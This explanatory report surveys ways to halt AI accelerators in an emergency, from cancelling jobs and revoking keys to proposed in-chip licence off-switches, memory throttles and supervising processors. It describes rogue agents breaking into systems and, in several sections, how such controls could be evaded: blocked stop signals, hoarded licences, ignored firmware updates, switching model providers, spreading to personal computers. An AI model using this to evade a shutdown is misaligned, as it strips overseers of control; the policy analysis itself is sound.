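# Halting AI accelerators in an emergency: how narrowly it can be done and what a broad halt would cost

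## What a halt of AI accelerators is and at what scales it can act

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images on a screen and which companies now install by the thousand in data centres. A halt of accelerators is an ordered stop of computation on these chips by any means, such as a software command, a mechanism inside the chip or a cut in the power supply. Policymakers usually have in mind a model that is doing serious harm and that its developer cannot or will not stop in the ordinary way, such as an AI agent (a model set up to act by itself) that is breaking into other organisations' computers. Stopping the chips would stop the model running on them, but it could also interrupt many other customers and services, because large operators share their hardware among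 them.

There appears to be no public record of anyone halting a whole fleet of accelerators in an emergency, so any estimate of how a halt would go rests on designs, simulations and outages with other causes. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and was still in committee in late November.

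### The hardware and who controls it

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, and one run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. In inference, also called serving, the finished model answers requests. A halt affects the two differently. Training software periodically saves the state of a run, at points called checkpoints, so operators can suspend a training job and resume it later from the saved state (*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, 2026). When inference is halted, users waiting for an answer do not get one. Inference also needs much less hardware than training. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the places that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than the places that could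 have produced it.

A server holds several accelerators, and a rack holds several servers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes AI workloads as large numbers of parallel operations that groups of chips perform together. A fast network therefore joins many racks into a cluster, whose chips can all work on one job. A site is a building or campus with one or more clusters. A fleet is all the accelerators that one operator runs or one halt order covers, and it may spread over many sites.

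Different parties control AI accelerators at different levels. The chip maker decides what mechanisms a chip contains. The data-centre operator can switch off a server, a rack or the whole building. The cloud company or AI developer that runs the cluster uses software called the control plane to start, assign, monitor and stop work on its machines. The electricity supplier controls the feed to the site, and network carriers control its outside connections. Each party controls only its own part, and one company's control plane does not control a competitor's chips.

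The developer of a model does not necessarily control the machines it runs on. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. When the resulting agent starts breaking into hospitals and utilities, the developer cannot stop the agent or the hardware. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a particular switch. This may be someone other than the developer or owner of the technology.

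Existing law does not match this division well. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal instruments for halting AI agents, lists six places where someone could interrupt a running system, including the servers, the processors and the power supply. No instrument now in force covers any of those three. Export controls come closest, but they govern who may acquire a chip, not what the chip does afterwards. The survey also found no instrument that provides for a halt at several of the six places at once.

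### Where a stop can act

The granularity of a stop is the smallest unit it can halt without halting others. The table lists these units in order, from the smallest unit of work to the largest body of hardware. A tenant, in the third row, is a customer whose work runs on hardware shared with other customers.

| Stopping point | Means of stopping it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The serving software refuses or cuts off one exchange with a model | Nothing |
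| Job | The operator's software ends one training run, evaluation or other task | Only work that depends on that job |
| Tenant | The cloud company suspends the customer's account and credentials | All of that customer's other work, harmless or not |
| Model | The developer or host takes the model out of service | Every other user's work with that model |
| Chip | The operator disconnects it; in proposed designs, its operating licence (a signed, expiring authorisation to compute) runs out | Everything on the chip, and often the rest of any job that spans it and other chips |
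| Cluster | The operator halts all its jobs, or cuts its network or power | Every job of every tenant in the cluster |
| Site | The operator shuts the building down, or outside suppliers cut its power or connections | All clusters on the site, and the ordinary servers and storage beside them |
| Fleet | The operator acts through its control plane, or shuts its sites one after another | All work of all tenants on the fleet |

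The halts in the first four rows stop work but leave the hardware running, while those in the last four stop the hardware and whatever is running on it. The rows are only roughly in order of size, because a large tenant may fill several clusters and a popular model may run on most of a fleet.

Some of the narrow stops already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a tool from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of deciding to do so.

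Stopping a model is different from stopping chips, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company moved it into higher-security environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. An operator with paying customers would want this result, because the restriction reduced compute for Astra-class models and left very few chips idle. The same approach would not help someone who did not know which model was at fault.

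Stopping a single chip is less precise than its row in the table suggests, because a powerful model runs across many machines. Axios concludes that there is "no single plug to pull". Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting one chip with disconnecting an entire data centre, and the contrast is fair as a statement about collateral damage (the harm done by stopping work that was not the target). Stopping one chip of two thousand may stall a training run, because the chips exchange results at every step. But if the chips are serving separate copies of a model, the other copies keep running. To be both narrow and effective, a chip-level stop has to reach the right set of chips together, and only the operator's records of which job runs where can identify that set.

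Operators can also throttle a chip or workload, which means slowing it instead of stopping it. GPUs have built-in controls that quickly reduce their power use, and a cluster's scheduling software can pause low-priority jobs or give them less hardware. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* discusses both as ways to relieve the electricity grid. The same controls would work in an emergency, although a slowed model would keep running.

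### Knowing what to stop

The table shows what each switch can single out once the target is known. Working out which workload, tenant and chips are behind an observed event is called attribution, and a fine-grained switch is of little use without it. Feldgoise and colleagues put the origin of the incident first among the things an official would have to settle before issuing a shutdown order. Only then can the official look for the least disruptive way to halt it, find whoever owns that switch and check afterwards that the halt worked.

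People who build and study these tools tend to think that identifying a rogue agent is harder than stopping it. When the security company CrowdStrike launched a product for terminating rogue agents, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the difficulty was knowing in time which agent to stop, not stopping it. Parnes works in the same industry as CrowdStrike, but researchers without a product to sell hold a similar view. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing a rogue system through its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and warn that the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

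Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. These records give some evidence of what a customer is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that used such signals to distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. They achieved this under cooperative conditions, and no one has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. In an emergency, responders would also need to know which AI job is the dangerous one, and distinguishing AI from other computing would help little because nearly everything on an accelerator cluster is AI.

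*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes three assumptions behind the simple proposal to switch the machine off: that someone identifies the dangerous activity in time, that it is confined to components within reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. The paper grants that these conditions can hold, particularly where a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested their procedures. The first condition is a matter of attribution, the second of reach, and the third of what else is running on the chips.

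### Coverage and collateral damage

To illustrate the trade-off between coverage and collateral damage, suppose a fleet has 100,000 accelerators in five clusters of 20,000. A suspect workload uses 2,000 of them, 1,900 in the first cluster and 100 in the second. The coverage of a halt is the share of the suspect workload that it stops, which here is the number of suspect accelerators stopped divided by 2,000. The simplest proxy for collateral damage is the number of uninvolved accelerators that the halt idles.

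| What the operator halts | Coverage | Uninvolved chips idled |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the suspect jobs | 100% | 0 |
| The first cluster | 95% | 18,100 |
| The first and second clusters | 100% | 38,000 |
| The whole fleet | 100% | 98,000 |

Halting the first cluster idles between nine and ten uninvolved chips for every suspect one. Adding the second cluster stops the last 100 suspect chips and idles another 19,900 uninvolved ones, or 199 for each suspect chip. Adding the other three clusters idles 60,000 more and stops no suspect chips. Halting the whole fleet makes sense only if the operator does not know where the workload is, does not trust the monitoring, or has no finer switch that works.

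A narrow halt can also miss part of a workload when attribution is imperfect. Suppose the operator has found the workload's jobs in the first cluster but does not know about the 100 chips it uses in the second. Stopping only the known jobs idles no uninvolved chips but reaches only 95% of the workload, and halting the entire first cluster would reach no more. The broader halt would help if the operator knew that the workload was in the first cluster but could not tell which jobs there belonged to it.

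Whether halting 95% of the chips is enough depends on the workload. If all 2,000 chips were running a single training job, losing 1,900 would stop it for the time being. If they were serving copies of a model that was attacking other systems, the remaining 100 might sustain the attack at a slower pace. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which responders must take away the system's capacity to operate freely, both globally and locally, but need not eradicate it. By that standard, halting the first cluster fails unless someone also isolates the 100 chips in the second.

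The number of idled chips is also a crude measure of harm, because the harm depends on what the chips were doing and how long the halt lasts. Some of the 18,100 may have been idle already, and a training run on others could resume from its last checkpoint, but a few dozen might have been serving a hospital.

### Beyond one fleet

The example also assumes that the suspect workload runs entirely within one operator's fleet, which may not be true. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the comparatively small program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its decisions. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's, or to a model abroad. The harness can run on ordinary computers, which an accelerator halt would not stop. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet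 would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong, since an agent can't make decisions without a model, but cutting a harness off from every model would require many companies in several countries to act at the same time.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told the same newspaper that a stop in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", since someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access. A global stop, the newspaper added, might mean shutting down the internet. Barnett and colleagues also consider it relatively straightforward technically to shut down a system confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The options left at that scale are extreme, and Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025)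 examines three of them: high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

Even a single data centre can be shut down quickly only by someone with access to the plug. Colgan and colleagues concluded that American officials outside the building could not lawfully cut its power fast enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

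## Switches and throttles inside the chip

A switch built into the accelerator would work regardless of how the site gets its electricity. Most proposals describe an off-switch that would stop the chip unless it keeps receiving fresh permission to compute. A newer proposal would throttle the chip by restricting its memory. Researchers have also designed a supervising processor that would sit beside the chip and apply different rules to different workloads.

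### How an embedded off-switch would work

In Ansari's judgement, the most detailed design for an off-switch is James Petrie's. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has permission. The permission comes from an operating licence, which the block obtains and uses up as follows:

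1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance (the number of operations it may still perform) is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number so long that it will almost certainly never recur. The chip's owner will usually pass this number on to the licensing authority, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
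4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip's results become faulty.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Because the chip stores only a public key, an attacker who took it apart would find no secret for forging licences. The large number of blocks also makes the design harder to defeat, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The design exists only on paper, but Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up around 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. Ansari considers that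 transistor budget tight once designers add protection against known attacks on such circuits.

### Which chips it could stop

The authority stops a chip by refusing to sign its requests, so it needs to know which chip each request comes from. In Petrie's main version, the nonce is random and contains no serial number. An owner with one banned chip and one permitted chip could therefore submit the banned chip's nonce as if it came from the permitted one. A variant builds the nonce from a permanent block number and a counter, which would tie each request to a particular chip.

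Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who stole one key could unlock only one batch. The authority could then stop a whole batch by no longer signing with that batch's key, whatever the owners claimed about their requests. But a batch might be spread across many customers and sites, so it might not match the cluster to be stopped.

The switch cannot single out a workload, because the allowance counts operations regardless of who ordered them. In the earlier example of 2,000 suspect accelerators in a fleet of 100,000, an authority with the operator's records could refuse renewals for exactly those chips. Any other work on them would stop too, and the operator's scheduling software might restart the suspect job on chips that still had licences. Petrie mentions licences for specific approved workloads, or for the weights of a specific model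 (the numbers that training produces), but only as future work.

### How long the halt would take

If the authority refuses to renew a chip's licence, the chip can still use up its remaining allowance. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each block receives two licences a day, so a licence would cover about 12 hours of full use. If chips renew only when their allowance runs out and the refusal comes at a random moment, a chip would have between zero and 12 hours of full use left, or 6 hours on average. The allowance measures operations, not time, so a chip running at half load would last twice as long.

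How quickly a job stops also depends on how it uses the chips. If a training run's 2,000 chips had renewed at random times over the previous 12 hours, the first would run out after about 22 seconds on average, which could be enough to stall the run. The operator could restart it without that chip but would soon lose another. If the chips had all started up together, they might renew together, and the run could continue for up to 12 hours. A model served from separate copies, each on its own chip, would shut down gradually, with about half the copies still running after 6 hours if renewal times were random.

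Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example days, for operators to restore a broken connection before legitimate chips stop. This would lengthen these delays, because a chip that receives no licence cannot distinguish a broken connection from a refusal. If it always keeps enough allowance to survive a three-day network failure, it will also run for at least three days after an emergency refusal. A shorter licence would make the halt faster but make ordinary network faults more likely to stop legitimate chips.

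*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version of the idea, which has the same problem. This version would add licensing to existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Each licence applies to one chip and permits a certain number of clock cycles. In Petrie's example, a licence for 10^15 cycles would last just over eight days on an NVIDIA A100 running at 1,410 MHz. Owners could also save up licences and continue computing after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the authority demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. In the 2025 design each licence has to match a fresh nonce, which makes hoarding harder, but Petrie specifies no upper limit on the allowance, so the authority would still have to control how far ahead it signed.

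In both designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. Someone who could briefly interrupt the power could therefore stop the chips at once, rather than wait for their allowances to run out. The chips would not start computing again without new licences or, in the earlier design, saved ones.

### Why the design withholds permission

An explicit "off" signal would stop a chip faster than letting its licence expire, if the signal arrived. Petrie does not rely on one because the chip might be in an unknown location, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) add in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop signal. They conclude that the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to refuse to renew a time-limited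 licence.

This argument assumes that the owner resists. A cooperative operator could stop the same chips much sooner through its control plane. The licence would be most useful when the operator was hostile, could not be reached or had lost control of its own software.

Licensed chips stop by default, so a long failure of the licensing service would halt every chip that depended on it, even if nobody had ordered a halt. An attacker who destroyed all copies of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and one who stole the keys would make the off-switch ineffective. Petrie's countermeasures include backup keys in several places, signatures that require several parties to cooperate, and emergency delivery of licences by satellite or on physical storage devices. These would reduce the risk, but hospitals and other customers could still lose service because of the switch.

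### Slowing the chip instead

Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University (2026) propose slowing accelerators by degrees, arguing in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic for many threats. They simulated an A100 and reduced its memory resources one at a time, down to one-eighth of the normal level.

They tested the effect on the two phases of language-model inference. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. In the second, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and spends much of its time waiting for data. They selected four of the controls they tested. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The fourth acts on shared memory, which despite its name is a small working memory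 inside each core.

| Control at its strongest setting | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache returns data at one-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| One-eighth as many simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. No single control strongly affects both phases, so slowing a model throughout a conversation would require at least two controls. However, most pairs of memory restrictions the team simulated slowed the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest, because both restrictions created the same bottleneck.

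None of the four controls needs more than about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), a negligible number on a modern GPU. In the prefill simulations, performance settled at its new level within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. At the A100's clock rate, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a unit error.

A throttle could act almost immediately, whereas an expiring licence might take hours or days. But the throttle needs a trigger, and Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect the threat. They suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority, and they acknowledge that a model or a human attacker might try to block the command. Petrie's design avoids this weakness. The two ideas could be combined. Ansari describes a licensing scheme, from a RAND report, under which a GPU falls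 to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

### Who else the throttle would slow

Ma and Forzani describe their throttle as selective. To test this, they applied the four controls to six programs for scientific computing, format conversion and graphics from NVIDIA's CUDA Samples collection. These programs slowed far less than the language-model calculations, except for FDTD3d, which relies heavily on shared memory and also slowed when the researchers restricted access to it. By comparison, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly every program along with the language model.

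These results show that the throttle can separate kinds of computation, but not that it can separate tenants. A hospital's language model performs much the same calculations as a suspect one, and the study's results suggest that the two would respond similarly. The main calculations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, three models from different developers, had almost identical sensitivity to the controls. This is good evidence that the throttle would work on many models, but for the same reason it would slow a harmless model as much as a dangerous one.

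The control that shrinks the L2 cache acts on the whole chip, so it cannot be applied to one user at a time. It resembles an Intel technology that can restrict the cache separately for each process, but the Princeton version lacks that feature. The shared-memory control is more promising because it can slow some cores while others run normally. To use it against one tenant, the operator would have to know which cores that tenant was using, as it might if it had partitioned the GPU among its customers.

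The six comparison programs are also a poor sample of what runs on an AI cluster. None was a medical-imaging network, for example. Such a network may rely on the same sort of dense arithmetic as prefill, and the study gives no indication of how much it would slow. The researchers also ran the programs at their default settings, which may use memory less heavily than commercial work does.

Throttling would cause less collateral damage than a complete halt. Under an 80% slowdown, a hospital assistant that normally answered in two seconds would take ten, which staff might tolerate for a while. But a rogue agent would also keep running, at a fifth of its pace. If it could divide its work among more machines, it could recover the lost speed by using five times as many chips.

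### A supervising processor beside the chip

The hardware would need information about what it was running to stop the suspect model and spare the hospital's. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting a small auxiliary computer, called a guarantee processor, beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. They call this system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The guarantee processor could read the instructions and data passing in and out of the accelerator and block any operation that broke its rules. The chip's owner might set those rules alone, or a group of states might have to agree on them.

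The rules could be narrower than a licence for the whole chip. For example, the guarantee processor might require a licence only for very large training runs, or an authority's signature for each run. It could also have a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that the chip may perform even after its licence expires. Authorities could add workloads to this list, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if the list covered most popular models, most inference chips could operate without any licence. A hospital could then keep using a listed model even if the authority refused all licences.

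This exemption could also protect a rogue agent, which might well be built on a popular model. If that model were on the list, refusing licences would stop other people's research and leave the agent running. Petrie and colleagues say that such irrevocable approvals can be risky, because a model's dangers may not become known until long after its release. Authorities would also have difficulty correcting a faulty baseline ruleset, since they could not reliably force owners to update it. The proposal would exempt small clusters as well, on the grounds that they can do little harm, but a cluster too small to create a dangerous model might still be large enough to run one.

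Emergency rules might also arrive late. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a firmware update about every three months, or more often when circumstances demand it, after which a chip without the update would stop working. But an uncooperative owner could ignore the update that shortened the interval and keep computing until the old interval ended. An authority also couldn't use the enclosure's optional self-destruct mechanism, which disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because the designers isolated the mechanism so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

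### How the hardware could recognise a workload

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several ways for a guarantee processor to identify a workload. One is to scan for patterns in power consumption, memory use and communication between chips. This would require no changes from the customer, but it would sometimes flag harmless work and miss prohibited work. An adversary could also keep modifying a prohibited job until it passed the scan.

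Alternatively, developers could declare the operations in their workload. The guarantee processor would recalculate a random sample to check that the accelerator had performed them as declared. Such declarations are harder to fake but generate a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, which adds up to 1 gigabyte per second for a job on 100,000 of them. The processors would have to share the checking. Operators could also restrict customers to approved programming tools that cannot express prohibited operations, though developers would have to adapt their work to those tools.

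None of these methods would necessarily identify the customer. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEG could not verify who really benefits from a workload. A rule could refer to a model, the size of a training run or the arrangement of a cluster, but the authority would still need the operator's records to stop one customer.

FlexHEG might stop a single job that spans many chips by cutting the connections between them. In one version of the design, each guarantee processor needs an outside authority's permission to send data to other chips, and that permission can expire. If the authority did not renew it, the chips could no longer exchange results and the job would fail. In principle, each chip could still do work that needed no connection to the others.

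A small prototype has shown that hardware can block individual jobs that lack approval. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate between an ordinary processor and an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. A separate authority seals each approved job with a secret key and a sequence number. The gate starts the accelerator only after checking the whole job and confirming that the approval hasn't been used before. In tests with a language model, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated.

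Each job in this experiment was a single matrix multiplication, much smaller than a training run or a customer's request. One pass through the model took 210 such jobs. The gate added about ten microseconds to each, or roughly two milliseconds per pass. It checked only where the accelerator should find its data and what size the matrices were, so it would not detect a different model's weights placed at the approved address. El-Hadedy leaves that problem to other security systems. The prototype shows that individual operations can be controlled on a small chip, but not that a data-centre GPU could recognise and stop one particular model.

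### How close these mechanisms are to use

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates seven ways of enforcing rules on AI hardware. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Could it stop chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
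| Cloud company denies a customer access | Currently deployable | It stops the customer's work, and the chips keep running |
| Limits on networking between chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | It could break up large jobs |
| Off-switch inside the chip | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically | Yes |
| Export controls | Currently deployable | No |
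| Compute licensing | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D for enforcement in hardware | Only if the hardware enforces the licence |
| Controls on chip-making equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for fuller controls | No |

Ansari rates remote disabling lower on politics than on engineering because many states would object to a foreign power being able to switch off their chips. More recent work has not solved the engineering problems. In July 2026 Ma and Forzani still described hardware enforcement as largely policy proposals. Their own contribution was a simulation, and El-Hadedy's prototype, published in November, ran on a small embedded chip. Some commercial products have related features. Intel On Demand, for example, lets customers pay to unlock functions already in a processor, but it was not built for emergencies.

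Existing AI chips also lack some of the security that a trustworthy off-switch would need. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected part of the host computer's main processor to verify their code, and manufacturers do not design commercial accelerators to withstand physical attacks. A firmware licence on such a chip might restrain an ordinary company but would be less reliable against an attacker with physical access.

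New hardware would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to their designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Until then, a halt that relied on the new mechanism would not stop the older chips.

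Firmware could be quicker. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust version of his licensing system would take about six months to develop, and he thought the H100 might already have the necessary security features. He argued that the system would be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because it would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. For the same reason, it could stop only whole chips. It would also need NVIDIA's cooperation, because the chips accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the company has publicly opposed kill switches in its products.

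## Finding and stopping one customer or one job

Operators routinely stop single jobs through the control plane, without special hardware, when a program hangs, a customer stops paying or a more urgent job needs the chips. The accelerators keep running for everyone else. In an emergency, the same commands would help only if the operator knew which job or customer to stop and still controlled the software that carries out the commands.

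### Jobs, machines, keys and accounts

On a cluster, a scheduler queues jobs, assigns chips to each one, and records who owns it and which machines it is using. When the operator cancels a job, the software signals all its processes to exit and kills any still running after a grace period. Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for running cluster jobs, both allow 30 seconds by default, which may be long enough for a training run to save a checkpoint. One command could therefore stop a suspect training run on all 2,000 of its chips, wherever they were in the cluster.

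However, a cancelled job can restart. Operators often set Kubernetes to replace any failed copy of a program, so that a service survives the loss of a machine. If responders delete the running copies but not the instruction to maintain them, new copies will soon start. The freed chips also go to the next job in the queue, which may have the same owner. Responders therefore have to cancel the job and also block its owner from submitting work.

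Many cloud customers rent virtual machines instead of submitting jobs to the provider's scheduler. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, and several can share one physical server. The customer controls everything inside it, so the provider usually cannot see or cancel individual jobs there. But the provider can stop the whole machine without the customer's cooperation. GPU virtual machines commonly have eight accelerators each, so a workload on 2,000 accelerators would fill 250 machines. Stopping them would also stop any harmless work the customer was running there, and the customer would lose anything it had not saved.

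A provider can stop a customer who uses a model over the internet by revoking a key rather than stopping a machine. The key is a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request to identify itself. Once the key is revoked, new requests fail, but requests already in progress may finish unless the provider cuts them off separately. If a firm uses one key for its customer-service chatbot, its invoicing software and an experimental agent, revoking that key cuts off all three.

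Specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity. Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents and divide them into small groups, so that they can revoke one group's access using their cloud platform's existing controls. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular suggests credentials that expire after a set time, like an operating licence for one agent instead of a whole chip.

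Suspending an account stops everything the customer runs with that provider. It is the quickest choice when responders know the customer but not the job. If the customer was running an AI agent, some actions the agent had already started may continue. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction already sent to another system, which stopping the agent may not cancel.

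A provider can also withdraw a model, which stops every customer from using it. This makes sense if the model itself is the danger, or if the suspect could easily open another account. The provider can withdraw only the copies it controls, as Gulf News points out. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

### Customers who share a chip

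A small model may need only a fraction of a modern GPU, so operators often divide one chip among several users. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a chip such as the A100 into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores, memory and share of the cache. The operator can stop the work in one partition while the other six keep running, which is more precise than any of the proposed licences would allow. A powerful model would normally need whole chips, often many, so in an emergency the partitions would mainly help to protect small workloads running beside the suspect one.

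Under time-sharing, several programs take turns using the whole chip, switching many times a second. The operator can end one program, and the others then get more turns. But they all share the same memory, and a serious fault in one can disrupt the rest. Time-sharing therefore suits users who trust one another, such as teams within a company, better than it suits unrelated customers.

Companies that serve large models usually share the hardware differently, by having one running copy of the model answer many customers at once. The delays in the decode phase arise largely because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text. The serving software therefore groups requests into a batch so that it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. Between steps, it removes finished requests and adds waiting ones.

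Suppose one copy of a model is processing 64 requests from 40 customers, and three of the requests come from a suspect. The software can drop those three before the next step and leave the other 61 running. Stopping the chips would interrupt all 64, because every core is using the same weights to process everyone's requests.

To cut the customer off completely, the provider must refuse its requests at every copy of the model. Providers normally do this at a gateway, which checks each customer's key before passing the request to a copy. Because the gateway identifies customers only by their keys, a provider whose suspect uses several accounts or someone else's key must link them to the suspect before it can stop all of the requests.

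### Microsoft's cut-off of one military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off one unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense from a set of its services. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees about the decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit that use.

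The company disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, rather than suspending the whole ministry. Subscriptions are the units into which Azure customers group their services. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith's statement therefore confirms that a large cloud company can stop part of one customer's work and leave the rest running, at least where the work is divided into separate subscriptions.

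Microsoft also made the decision without reading the customer's data. It examined its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's account. But Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its customer privacy commitments. Much of the evidence about what the ministry used the services for came from outside the company.

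Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) dates the announcement to 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article, which would be slow in an emergency. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces later Guardian reporting that the unit appeared to have moved the surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft was conducting a review rather than responding to an attack, so the 50 days are weak evidence of how fast it could act. The reported move is more relevant to an emergency halt, because a rogue agent's operator could also change providers.

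### Working out whose job it is

Responders often start with something that happened on another organisation's system, such as a connection from an unfamiliar IP address. If the address belongs to a cloud company, the company may be able to tell from its logs which virtual machine was using the address at the time and which account was paying for it. Each step depends on accurate records, and tracing is harder if many customers share one outgoing address or the traffic passed through another company's service.

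Organisations that run agents could make this search easier. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC encourages organisations to use IP addresses that outsiders can look up and to add identifying information to their agents' messages. A victim could then contact the right operator directly. This would help most when a well-meaning organisation's agent had gone wrong, since a criminal would have no reason to label an attack.

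Billing data can show who was using which chips, but Ansari notes that each provider sees only its own customers, and no provider's records cover privately owned hardware. Identity checks can add the customer's name, its ultimate owners and the stated purpose of the work. A customer that one provider turns away can still divide its work among others. Ansari also describes Egan and Heim's proposal that providers count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and raise a warning when the total approaches a regulatory threshold. This might find someone training a very large model, but an agent that used little hardware would stay below the threshold.

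Power readings are even less specific. Ansari reports that the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial models can also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

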